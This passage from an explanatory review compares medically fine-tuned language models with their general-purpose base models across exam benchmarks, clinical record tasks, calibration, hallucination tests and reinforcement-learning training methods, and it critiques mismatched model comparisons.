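Eight of the nine models with exam results improved on exams, but only three of the 12 improved on the short clinical tasks. An exam gain of two or three points therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will work with a patient's records.

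Two measures account for much of the decline. The first is how often a model correctly gives no answer when the patient's record doesn't contain the information. The medical models built on Llama 3 and 3.1 scored between 13 and 79 points lower on this than their base models. The second is the share of the ICD-10 codes a model produces that are real. Low-scoring models sometimes produced codes by counting upwards from the previous one. Some models also repeated themselves endlessly or ignored instructions. A test with four options and one right answer barely measures whether a model can follow a task or report that information is missing.

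Dada and colleagues suspect that training data quality matters, since many developers used machine-generated examples. Internist.ai 7b, whose developers used high-quality data, gained the most on the long tasks, at 5.5 points. But it also had a weak base model, Mistral 7B v0.1, and nearly all the improvements on the long tasks came from models with that base.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, chosen because the medical models had probably not seen them in training. The study also used clinical tasks from the set that Dada and colleagues had assembled. On the *JAMA* cases, OpenBioLLM-70B got 66.4% right and Llama 3 70B Instruct got 65%. On the *New England Journal* cases, OpenBioLLM-8B got 30% and Llama 3 8B Instruct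 got 64.3%. General-purpose models usually did better on the other tasks, and the medical models hallucinated more. The two studies share authors and tasks, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The 34-point gap between the two small models is the most dramatic result in these studies, but the models are poorly matched. OpenBioLLM-8B was compared with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had further trained to follow instructions, but according to Jeong and colleagues it was built from the plain version of Llama 3 8B. Some of the gap may therefore reflect Meta's extra training rather than harm from the medical training. Dada and colleagues used the same mismatched pair. In Jeong and colleagues' exam tests with three examples, OpenBioLLM-8B tied with the plain version on 61.5% of the datasets and lost more often than it won on the rest. The 70B models are properly matched, and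 they differed by only 1.4 points on the *JAMA* cases.

BioMistral-7B looks better or worse depending on which model it is compared with. Its base model is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, but Dada and colleagues also tested the later v0.2 for reference. In their ICD-10 coding task, v0.1 scored 13.9, BioMistral-7B 22.0 and v0.2 30.0. Only the comparison with v0.1 measures the effect of medical training, which clearly helped with coding. A hospital would still have done better to use v0.2, the newer general-purpose model.

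Neither study describes searching for the best prompt for each model, as Jeong and colleagues did, so prompts may account for some of the differences. Still, other studies have found similar results on quite different tasks. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM were worse than general-purpose counterparts at judging how well articles reported clinical trials, although such articles closely resemble the medical models' training data. The researchers point out that most of the judgments only required finding information in the text. *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping* describes medical models doing worse at identifying rare diseases in clinical reports, and attributes this partly to a poor understanding of instructions.

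### Older models, multiple choice and tone

All the base models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the medical models came from small teams working with public data. A developer with better data or a different training method may get stronger results. For example, in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), Google's MedGemma 4B scored 6.8 points higher on MedQA than the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B with the same prompt template.

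Jeong and colleagues also tested only questions with a fixed set of answers. They accept that medical models might do better at giving patients advice or writing discharge instructions. The tasks Dada and colleagues used partly fill this gap, and the medical models mostly did worse on them. But summarising a record is different from advising a worried patient, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

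None of the three studies measured tone, and a multiple-choice answer such as "C" has no tone to measure. The lack of an accuracy gain therefore doesn't imply that medical training made these models sound more expert. The training may have left their tone unchanged too, or it may have made their writing worse, as it evidently did for the models that got stuck repeating themselves. To find out, researchers would have to collect free-text answers from both models in a pair and rate tone separately from content.

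Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They trained eight of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. They blended each trained version with the original model so that it could still hold a conversation, then measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and had GPT-5-mini compare its free-text answers with the original's.

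The judge's preference for the trained models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while those for factuality kept rising until the end of training. The researchers also measured how far each model's word choice had moved from the original's, which required no judge. This measure reached 90% of its eventual change after 1.9 billion tokens. A developer who stopped training when the answers stopped sounding better would therefore have stopped before accuracy had finished improving.

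This agrees with the experiments on teaching tone and facts separately, but the evidence is weaker than the medians suggest. Only six models had usable curves for both measures. Five of them showed the preference gain first, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The ratings also didn't separate expert tone from other qualities of the writing, so some of the early improvement may have been better German, which a patient would notice as readily as a more professional tone.

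## Medical fine-tuning, confidence and hallucination

A medical model can be as accurate as its base model and still be riskier to use if it assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers. Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy in their matched tests but not confidence. Keng and Sun (2026) measured both in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical text, and then looked inside the two models to find out what the fine-tuning had changed.

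### Medical terms and ordinary words

Keng and Sun built two tasks from the terms in README, a collection of words and phrases from hospital notes. Medical experts had marked each term as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education.

In the definition task, the model must choose the right definition of a term from five options, given the note the term comes from. The four wrong definitions belong to other terms but resemble the right one. For "aorta", the right answer is "The main trunk of the systemic arteries", and the wrong ones describe other large blood vessels.

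In the jargon task, the model is given a term and its note and has to predict whether the term is specialised medical language that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the 2,990 test terms count as jargon.

| Task | Guessing | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 20% | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Recognising jargon | 50% | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

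The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On definitions they overlap, so the two-point difference may well be due to chance. It shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. On jargon the intervals don't overlap, and Instruct led under all five wordings of the prompt, by 4.2 to 9.3 points. These results give no sign that fine-tuning on medical text taught the model what more medical terms mean, which is surprising.

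On 565 of the jargon questions, only one model was wrong: UltraMedical on 368 and Instruct on 197. In all but one of these errors, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary term, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. Instruct nearly always made the opposite mistake. For example, it missed that "dressings" meant wound coverings and that "compression" meant a treatment for diseased veins.

UltraMedical was also surer of its errors. Before answering, each model gives a score to "yes" and a score to "no", and the distance between the two scores is its confidence margin. In the cases where only UltraMedical was wrong, its margin averaged 3.04. Where only Instruct was wrong, its margin averaged 1.64. With two options, a margin m corresponds to a probability of

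1 ÷ (1 + e^−m)

for the chosen answer, so a margin of 3.04 means about 95% and a margin of 1.64 about 84%. The calibration plots for both tasks agree with this. When UltraMedical assigned a high probability to its answer, it was right less often than the probability implied, and the shortfall was smaller for Instruct.

The jargon labels are questionable, though. All the terms, including the "ordinary" ones, came from README, where experts had marked them all as hard. Keng and Sun moved a term to the ordinary group if a program found its medical definition similar enough to a non-medical definition in Wiktionary. "Elevated" clearly belongs in that group, but other terms may not. Doubtful labels would help explain why both models scored so close to guessing.

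The errors in both directions add up to 565 disagreements between the two models. In 563 of them, UltraMedical's answer was "jargon" and Instruct's was "not jargon", a result that doesn't depend on the labels. The fine-tuning apparently made the model more likely to call something jargon and changed its answers on this task little otherwise. But "yes" meant jargon in every wording that Keng and Sun tried, so UltraMedical may simply have become more likely to answer "yes" in general.

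Whether this makes UltraMedical a worse model depends on the use. In software that explains hospital notes to patients, UltraMedical would define "vaccination" for people who already know the word, but Instruct would leave "compression" unexplained, which could matter more to the patient. The excess confidence is more clearly a fault, because software that used these probabilities to decide which answers a person should check would let more of UltraMedical's errors through.

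### What the fine-tuning changed inside the model

Both models consist of 1,056 components. Most are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and the rest are MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Every component adds something to the final score of each possible answer, so the score is a sum:

score of an answer = Σ (weight of the component × its contribution to that answer)

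All the weights are normally 1, so Keng and Sun could treat a single component's contribution as the whole score and count how often it picked the right answer.

The same four components ranked highest on definitions in both models. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on jargon, where 1 would mean identical rankings and disagreements near the top count most. Removing the 20 best components reduced both models to guessing on definitions, and it made little difference whether Keng and Sun chose those 20 from the model's own ranking or the other model's. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have amplified some components without changing where the knowledge is stored.

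To test this, they fitted a new weight for each component using 1,200 practice terms and left the rest of the model unchanged. UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while Instruct's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. Measured against the original Instruct, UltraMedical's gap narrowed from 5.7 points to 2.7, although the paper's abstract describes it as closed. On definitions, re-weighting raised UltraMedical's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

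The procedure almost switched off two of UltraMedical's components, both of which had pushed strongly towards "jargon". In Instruct, it kept 39% of the weight of one and 27% of the other. With the new weights, UltraMedical stopped labelling "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. But the same two components were among the best at choosing definitions, so a developer could not simply delete them. A component that responds to medical meaning helps the model find the right definition but misleads it about whether a layperson knows the word.

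Llama could recognise some technical vocabulary before medical fine-tuning. In a parallel test on materials science abstracts, one of Instruct's attention heads, used alone, classified 76.9% of terms correctly, compared with 73.9% for the whole model. The same head was among the better ones on medical jargon but close to guessing on general yes-or-no questions. This fits the experiments on tone, in which fine-tuning easily strengthened an ability the model already had. It is only a hint about expert register, however, because these tests did not measure how the model writes.

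Keng and Sun studied only one pair of small models, and UltraMedical's developers chose its training data and method, so the results may reflect those choices rather than medical training in general. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical version for a cleaner comparison but could not get a reliable one. Their method also counts only what each component adds directly to the score. A component can also change what later components receive, so knowledge could have moved in ways the method does not measure. All the confidence figures are internal probabilities. Both models answered with a single letter, so a user would have seen no difference in how sure they sounded.

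### Calibration in other medical models

Du, Wang and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, 2025) measured stated confidence instead. They gave four vision-language models 1,179 questions about medical images and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 50% being no better than chance.

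| Model | Kind | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28% | 49.48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General-purpose | 32.70% | 56.35% |
| Molmo | General-purpose | 27.68% | 51.92% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 49.64% |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But Molmo is from a different model family and a different organisation, so the 17-point difference could have many causes. LLaVA-NeXT is a fairer comparison because the version tested uses a Mistral 7B language model, as LLaVA-Med does. The difference between those two is smaller, at about 12 points, but they aren't a matched pair either, because LLaVA-NeXT is a newer general-purpose model and not the one LLaVA-Med's developers started from.

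MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest calibration error of the four models. This is also evidence against the suggestion that medical models as a group are badly calibrated. The test didn't include its base model, so the result doesn't prove that medical training helped.

A model can also have a higher ECE than another without sounding surer. Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer, and one gets 46% right and the other 62%. Their ECEs would be 44% and 28%, close to the figures for LLaVA-Med and Molmo. The AUROC column may be more worrying for users, because the stated confidence of all four models was almost useless for picking out wrong answers.

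General-purpose models are overconfident about medical images even without medical fine-tuning. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models with 2 billion to 38 billion weights. They asked each question 20 times and used the consistency of the answers to measure the model's confidence. Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95% but answered 65% of the questions correctly. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

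Much of this miscalibration is easy to correct. Byun and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit a simple curve that converts a model's raw confidence into its actual accuracy at that level. For confidence stated in words, this cut the mid-sized models' average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. But the conversion keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. If a model gives a wrong diagnosis higher confidence than a right one, it will still do so after the conversion.

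The best evidence in favour of medical models comes from *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues turned entries from a large medical database into true-or-false statements that each depend on one fact, such as whether a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor. MeLLaMA-13B, a medical model, was fairly well calibrated when its confidence was above 50%. Meditron-7B, another medical model, was overconfident when its confidence was between about 40% and 80%. Small general-purpose models from four families were mostly worse calibrated, and some were overconfident at one confidence level and underconfident at another. The results are given as curves, without error figures, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

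The medical models were also more accurate. MeLLaMA-13B judged 83% of the statements correctly and Meditron-7B 82%, level with the average for OpenAI's models, while the Llama 3 models averaged 68%. Three of every four statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 75%, more than the Llama 3 average. The difference was clearest on the true statements, of which MeLLaMA-13B correctly identified 79%, Meditron-7B 74% and the Llama 3 models 39%.

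These results seem to conflict with Meditron's weak performance in the matched tests. One possible reason is that training on medical literature is best at teaching single facts in database form, while exam questions and patient notes require more than that. But Li and colleagues' comparison isn't matched, because Meditron-7B's developers built it from Llama 2, which the study did not test, and the Llama 3 average includes models with only 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

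### Where the figures of 76.6% and 51.3% come from

Another way to look for dangerous errors is to count hallucinations. In the abstract of their review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) report that general-purpose models gave a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers, compared with 51.3% for medical models. They take this as a sign that narrow fine-tuning can itself cause hallucinations.

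As the review's main text acknowledges, these figures come from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones. The test, Med-HALT, consists of text, although the review is about medical imaging. Some questions check whether a model can detect a wrong suggested answer, a set of options with no right answer, or a nonsense question. Others ask for the title or web link of a research article, given its abstract or catalogue number. Inventing a link is a hallucination, but a model that does so may still answer medical questions correctly.

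The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven general-purpose models and four medical ones make 28 pairs, and the reported test statistic means that the general-purpose model scored higher in 27 of them. The probability of so uneven a result by chance is 0.012. The review gives it as less than 0.001 in one place, which is impossible with only 11 models, because the probability would be about 0.006 even if the general-purpose model had scored higher in all 28 pairs.

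The result can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The general-purpose group included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, which scored 87.6%. The medical group included MedGemma, whose scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. The paper's first version compared three medical models built from Llama models (PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare) with general-purpose models that included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0. The figures are useful to a hospital choosing between these products, but they provide little evidence about whether PMC-LLaMA hallucinates more than the Llama model it came from.

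Kim and colleagues argue that broad language understanding and reasoning matter more for reliability than medical data does. This is plausible, and the comparison gives it limited support. Alshahrani and Behzad go further and blame overfitting. They suggest that fine-tuning on narrow material makes the patterns a model learned in training so strong that they override the evidence it is given. Testing this explanation would require measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning.

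*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) has the same problem on a smaller scale. It reports an overall hallucination rate of 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 44.6% and 57.3% for BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B. The models are similar in size, but the three medical models were built from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the original Llama, none of which was tested. Two of the three also start from earlier generations of Llama than the model they are compared with.

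### Questions about medical images that contain a trap

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart traces and tissue samples. A quarter of the questions are ordinary, and the rest contain a trap. Each trap question either applies to a different type of image from the one shown, includes a false assumption, or explicitly suggests a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

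| Model | Ordinary | Wrong image type | False assumption | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |

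Cao and Peng match two medical models with general-purpose models by size, comparing MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5. The general-purpose model won on all five types of image, and they conclude that progress from medical fine-tuning may be an illusion. However, neither pair compares a medical model with the model it was fine-tuned from. Google built MedGemma on its own Gemma 3, which wasn't in the test, not on Alibaba's Qwen. LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-1.5 belong to the same family, but LLaVA-Med's developers didn't start from LLaVA-1.5.

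Model generation is another possible explanation for the scores in the table. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, both general-purpose models one generation apart, scored 40.0% and 72.9%. That 33-point difference is nearly as large as the 37-point difference between MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Size also matters. MedGemma-27B did no better than MedGemma-4B on the ordinary questions but caught far more of the traps. Over all combinations of image and question type, MedGemma-27B's ranking did not differ significantly from those of the three models with higher overall scores.

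Still, MedGemma-4B trailed Qwen3-VL-4B by 14 points on ordinary questions and by 72 points on questions with a false assumption. A doctor who asks about the fracture in an X-ray without a fracture needs to be told that there isn't one. MedGemma-4B answered only about one in forty such questions correctly, and LLaVA-Med answered none of 250 correctly. Either LLaVA-Med accepted the assumption every time or, like some of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested, it often failed to answer in the required form. Fine-tuning on medical questions whose premises are always sound could teach a model never to challenge them, but only a test that includes the base model could show whether that happened here.

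### Recognising an invented answer

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did compare two models from one family, the same pair that Keng and Sun later studied. Their benchmark measures whether a model can detect hallucinations, not how often it produces them. They took 10,000 questions about medical research and had a Qwen model write a false but plausible answer to each. The tested models then had to say whether an answer was a hallucination, with or without relevant background from the research literature.

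The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are invented, with recall, the share of invented answers that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Leaving out the much larger GPT-4o, the general-purpose models averaged 0.533 without background and the medical ones 0.522. With background, the averages were 0.784 and 0.660. Pandit and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are better at this task. But they tested only four medical models, and one of them, OpenBioLLM-8B, got worse with background, scoring 0.424. Excluding that model, the medical average with background would be 0.739.

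| | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| F1 without background | 0.522 | 0.619 |
| Precision without background | 0.791 | 0.657 |
| F1 with background | 0.797 | 0.773 |
| Precision with background | 0.775 | 0.679 |

So UltraMedical did better than Instruct when it had to rely on its training and slightly worse when it was given the facts. Taken at face value, this favours the medical fine-tuning. Working backwards from the formula, we estimate that UltraMedical caught about 59% of the invented answers without background, compared with 39% for Instruct.

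UltraMedical also raised more false alarms. About a third of the answers it flagged were correct, compared with a fifth for Instruct. F1 can be fairly high despite many false alarms. If half the answers in a test are invented, a program that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than either model scored without background. UltraMedical's higher score may therefore be due as much to a tendency to flag answers as to medical knowledge. It was also more likely than Instruct to call a word jargon.

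Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". Most of the medical models hardly ever did, but UltraMedical chose it for 30% of the questions and Instruct for 2%. This seems to conflict with Keng and Sun's finding that UltraMedical was the more overconfident of the two, but they measured internal probabilities on other tasks, and a model's stated uncertainty need not match those probabilities. Answering "not sure" more often didn't make UltraMedical's other answers more reliable. Only 49% of the answers it flagged as invented really were, compared with 90% for Instruct.

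## Newer medical models that beat their base models

Most of the medical training in the matched tests consisted of predicting or copying text. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, and their results look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Five of the six recent medical models it included beat their general-purpose base models on tasks with checkable answers.

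### Six medical models and their base models

A program can check the answers in 19 of the benchmarks, which include licensing exams, medical calculations and questions about long patient files. The other 11 mostly require free-text answers, which LLM judges grade, and only 12 models were tested on them. Warner and colleagues excluded older medical models as severely outdated, so their findings don't conflict with the earlier null results.

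The models are ranked by win rate, which isn't the same as accuracy. On each dataset, a model scores 1 for every other model it beats, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its win rate is the average. The overall win rate gives more weight to larger datasets. A gain of one percentage point on an exam can move a model past ten others if they all score between 70% and 71%, while a gain of five points may move it past none if scores are far apart. So a higher win rate means that a model moved up the ranking, but it doesn't measure how many more questions the model got right.

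The table gives win rates on the checkable tasks and the hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips that each model needed for them.

| Medical model | Base model | Win rate: base | Win rate: medical | Hours: base | Hours: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | 3 | 25 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 | 3 | 17 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | 6 | 40 |
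| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 | 17 | 69 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | 6 | 47 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 | 403 | 241 |

The gains held on most of the datasets. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models often gave the right answer in the wrong format, which had lowered their scores in earlier tests. They therefore wrote a marking program that accepts the letter, the text of the answer, or both.

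The researchers point out that the comparison for Baichuan-M2 is uneven, because it is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and its base model isn't. The other gains may have a similar cause. All five medical models that gained needed at least four times as many computing hours as their base models, probably because they wrote much more before answering. Baichuan-M3, the only one that didn't gain, needed fewer. Hours are a rough measure, since the researchers hadn't optimised the software for every model, but the pattern holds for all six models. In the same tests, OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss 20b rose from 0.482 to 0.536 when the researchers turned its reasoning setting from low to high. That increase, which involved no medical training, is about as big as the largest gains in the table.

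A model that gets more answers right by reasoning longer is still more accurate, but this doesn't show whether the medical content of the training mattered. To find out, researchers would have to train Gemma to reason at the same length about other subjects and then give it the medical tests.

In the MedGemma comparisons, the researchers also ran the two models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. MedGemma ran at 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, and Gemma 3 ran at 1, where it often picks a less likely one. Gemma 3 may have gotten fewer answers right as a result. Baichuan-M3 and its base model ran with the same settings. The figures for AntAngelMed are doubtful because a second table in the paper lists it at 0.489 and its base model at 0.487, which is almost no gain.

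Baichuan-M2 also scored slightly below Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general-purpose model of similar size, which reached 0.559. When the researchers gave Baichuan-M3 a calculator and a code interpreter for medical calculations, it got 77 questions wrong that it had got right without them. In 96% of those cases, it never used the tools. The researchers suspect that its further training damaged its ability to call them.

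### Why rewarding right answers might work better than copying

According to Ren and colleagues, MedGemma and Baichuan-M2 both went through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Baichuan-M2's developers also added worked reasoning to the continued pretraining text and combined rewards from fixed rules with rewards from a model. The developers of another medical model, AlphaMed, used a simple reward for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions and gave the model no worked reasoning to copy.

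Suppose a model learns by copying a 300-token explanation that ends with the answer "B". The training software scores it on all 300 tokens, but only one is the answer and many of the others are phrasing, so the model can improve its score a good deal by learning to write like the original.

Now suppose the model writes eight explanations of its own, and two of them end with the right letter. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In the usual method, the training software compares each explanation's score with this average. It makes the two right explanations, which are 0.75 above the average, more probable, and the six wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it, less probable. All eight may sound equally expert, but only the final letter affects the score.

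If all eight attempts are wrong, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of training can therefore help a model use knowledge it sometimes recalls, but it is poor at teaching facts the model has never seen.

*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the missing-fact problem with an invented drug, AHA-Medicine, which was mentioned only in a set of answers written for the experiment. A model that learned only from its own attempts never produced the name. A model that first copied the written answers learned to repeat the name, but not to recognise that the drug was fictitious, although the reward for doing so was twice as high.

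Adding the written answers to reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem by itself. In that method, the push towards a token depends on how probable the model already considers it:

push in reinforcement learning ∝ p × (1 − p)

push in supervised fine-tuning ∝ 1 − p

For a token with a probability of 0.001, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 1, so training pushes the model toward an unfamiliar drug name, which it most needs to learn, only a thousandth as strongly. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty for improbable tokens. They also kept a written answer for training only if it scored higher than all eight of the model's own attempts. The resulting model learned the drug's name and then learned that the drug was fictitious.

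They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with pretraining only, on 20,000 medical tasks. Half were exam questions, and a program checked the answers against the answer key. The other half were open questions that GPT-5 Chat had written from published case reports, each with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A small language model used the rubrics to mark the answers. The table shows the results of training with each kind of reward alone and with both. In HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI, an LLM judge marks answers against criteria written by doctors. The other three tests are multiple choice.

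| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro (medical) | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| New method, exam questions only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| New method, rubric questions only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| New method, both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| Copying GPT-5 Chat's answers | 30.4 | 49.7 | 72.5 | 21.7 |
| Learning from its own attempts, both | 59.8 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |

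Training on exam questions doubled the MedXpertQA score but hardly changed the HealthBench score. Training on rubrics nearly tripled the HealthBench score but left the MedXpertQA score at 12.5%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing on questions with about ten options. Which model seems more competent to a developer therefore depends on which benchmark they use.

The last two rows show that plain copying did about as well on the exams as reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, but fell far behind on HealthBench. Copying a strong model's answers to exam questions differs from copying journal prose because the answers contain the facts and steps needed for the exam. The best results came from combining the two methods, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

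Most of the gain over the first row is also unrelated to medicine. Qwen3-8B, the general-purpose model that Alibaba made from the same pretrained weights, scored 56.6 on Medbullets, 78.5 on MMLU-Pro and 18.8 on MedXpertQA. The model trained on both kinds of question scored about 7, 3 and 6 points higher.

Chen and colleagues ran a better test by starting from a finished general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-27B, and fine-tuning it on a larger set of tasks to make HuatuoGPT-3-27B. Its score rose from 80.5 to 87.3 on Medbullets, from 84.8 to 87.5 on MMLU-Pro and from 40.8 to 48.1 on MedXpertQA. Medbullets has only 308 questions, so that gain is about 21 questions. MedXpertQA has around 2,450, and the gain of about 180 right answers is far more than chance would produce. The exam questions used in training came from other collections, so the model hadn't practised on the test. The developers ran these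 comparisons themselves, but the results are strong evidence that medical fine-tuning can still make a good recent model more accurate.

### From exam questions to hospital records

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights, with their base models on eight sets of mostly exam-style questions. Twelve scored higher than their base models. MedGemma 4B averaged 51.6%, compared with 44.0% for its base model, and BioMed-R1-8B averaged 61.3%, compared with 51.5% for its base model, Llama 3.1. ClinicalGPT-R1 scored lower than its base model, but its weights appear to have been faulty.

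UltraMedical also improved, scoring 69.8% on MedQA, compared with 51.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Keng and Sun had found no sign that its knowledge of medical terms had increased. Its training may have improved its reasoning with existing knowledge, or its ability to answer questions like MedQA's.

However, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B had the highest average, 66.0%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with half as many weights, averaged 62.5%, which also beat every medical model. As in the coding test with BioMistral-7B, a newer general-purpose model beat medical versions of older ones. The comparison included no medical version of Qwen3, so it doesn't show that medical training failed.

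Ren and colleagues also built MR-Bench, a test based on real hospital records of 1,000 admissions from four periods. The model reads the patient's diagnoses, history of the illness, allergies and existing medicines. In one task it chooses the missing drugs from eight options, some of which interact dangerously with the right ones. In the other it chooses the procedures. Both tasks can have several right answers. The table shows average accuracy on the two tasks.

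| Base model | Medical model | Base | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | m1-7B-23K | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 28.5% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedS³-8B | 28.5% | 43.3% |

MedGemma 4B, which had gained nearly eight points on exams, lost ten here. Most of the loss came from procedures, where its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. Ren and colleagues suggest that medical training data, most of it taken from exams or written by other models, doesn't reflect how complicated real records are. The unusual format may also have contributed, since a model trained on exams with one right answer might stop after choosing one answer.

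Every medical model built on Llama 3.1 beat it, some by a wide margin. But Llama 3.1 started from a very low score, and most of its medical versions only reached roughly the level of the base Qwen2.5. In the two HuatuoGPT-o1 models, much the same training added nine points to Llama and less than one to Qwen. The training may have given Llama a skill that Qwen already had, such as working through a long question with several answers.

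MR-Bench counts what the hospital did as the right answer, though another doctor might reasonably have chosen differently. This limits how high any model can score, but it doesn't obviously favour a base model over its medical version.

### When the model can read the studies

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested whether medical training still helps when the evidence is available, since doctors and models with search tools rarely have to answer from memory. Models wrote a conclusion for each of 81 meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of many studies. Three LLM judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

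| What the model could read | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the title | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Summaries of all the right studies | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| The right summaries with their findings reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Given only the title, MedGemma outscored Gemma by a statistically significant 0.40 points. When both models could read the right summaries, the lead shrank to 0.14 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Gemma with the summaries also did better than MedGemma without them, so supplying the evidence helped more than the medical training. But MedGemma still led by 0.31 when the models were given five search results per query, so medical training may help somewhat when the search returns irrelevant papers.

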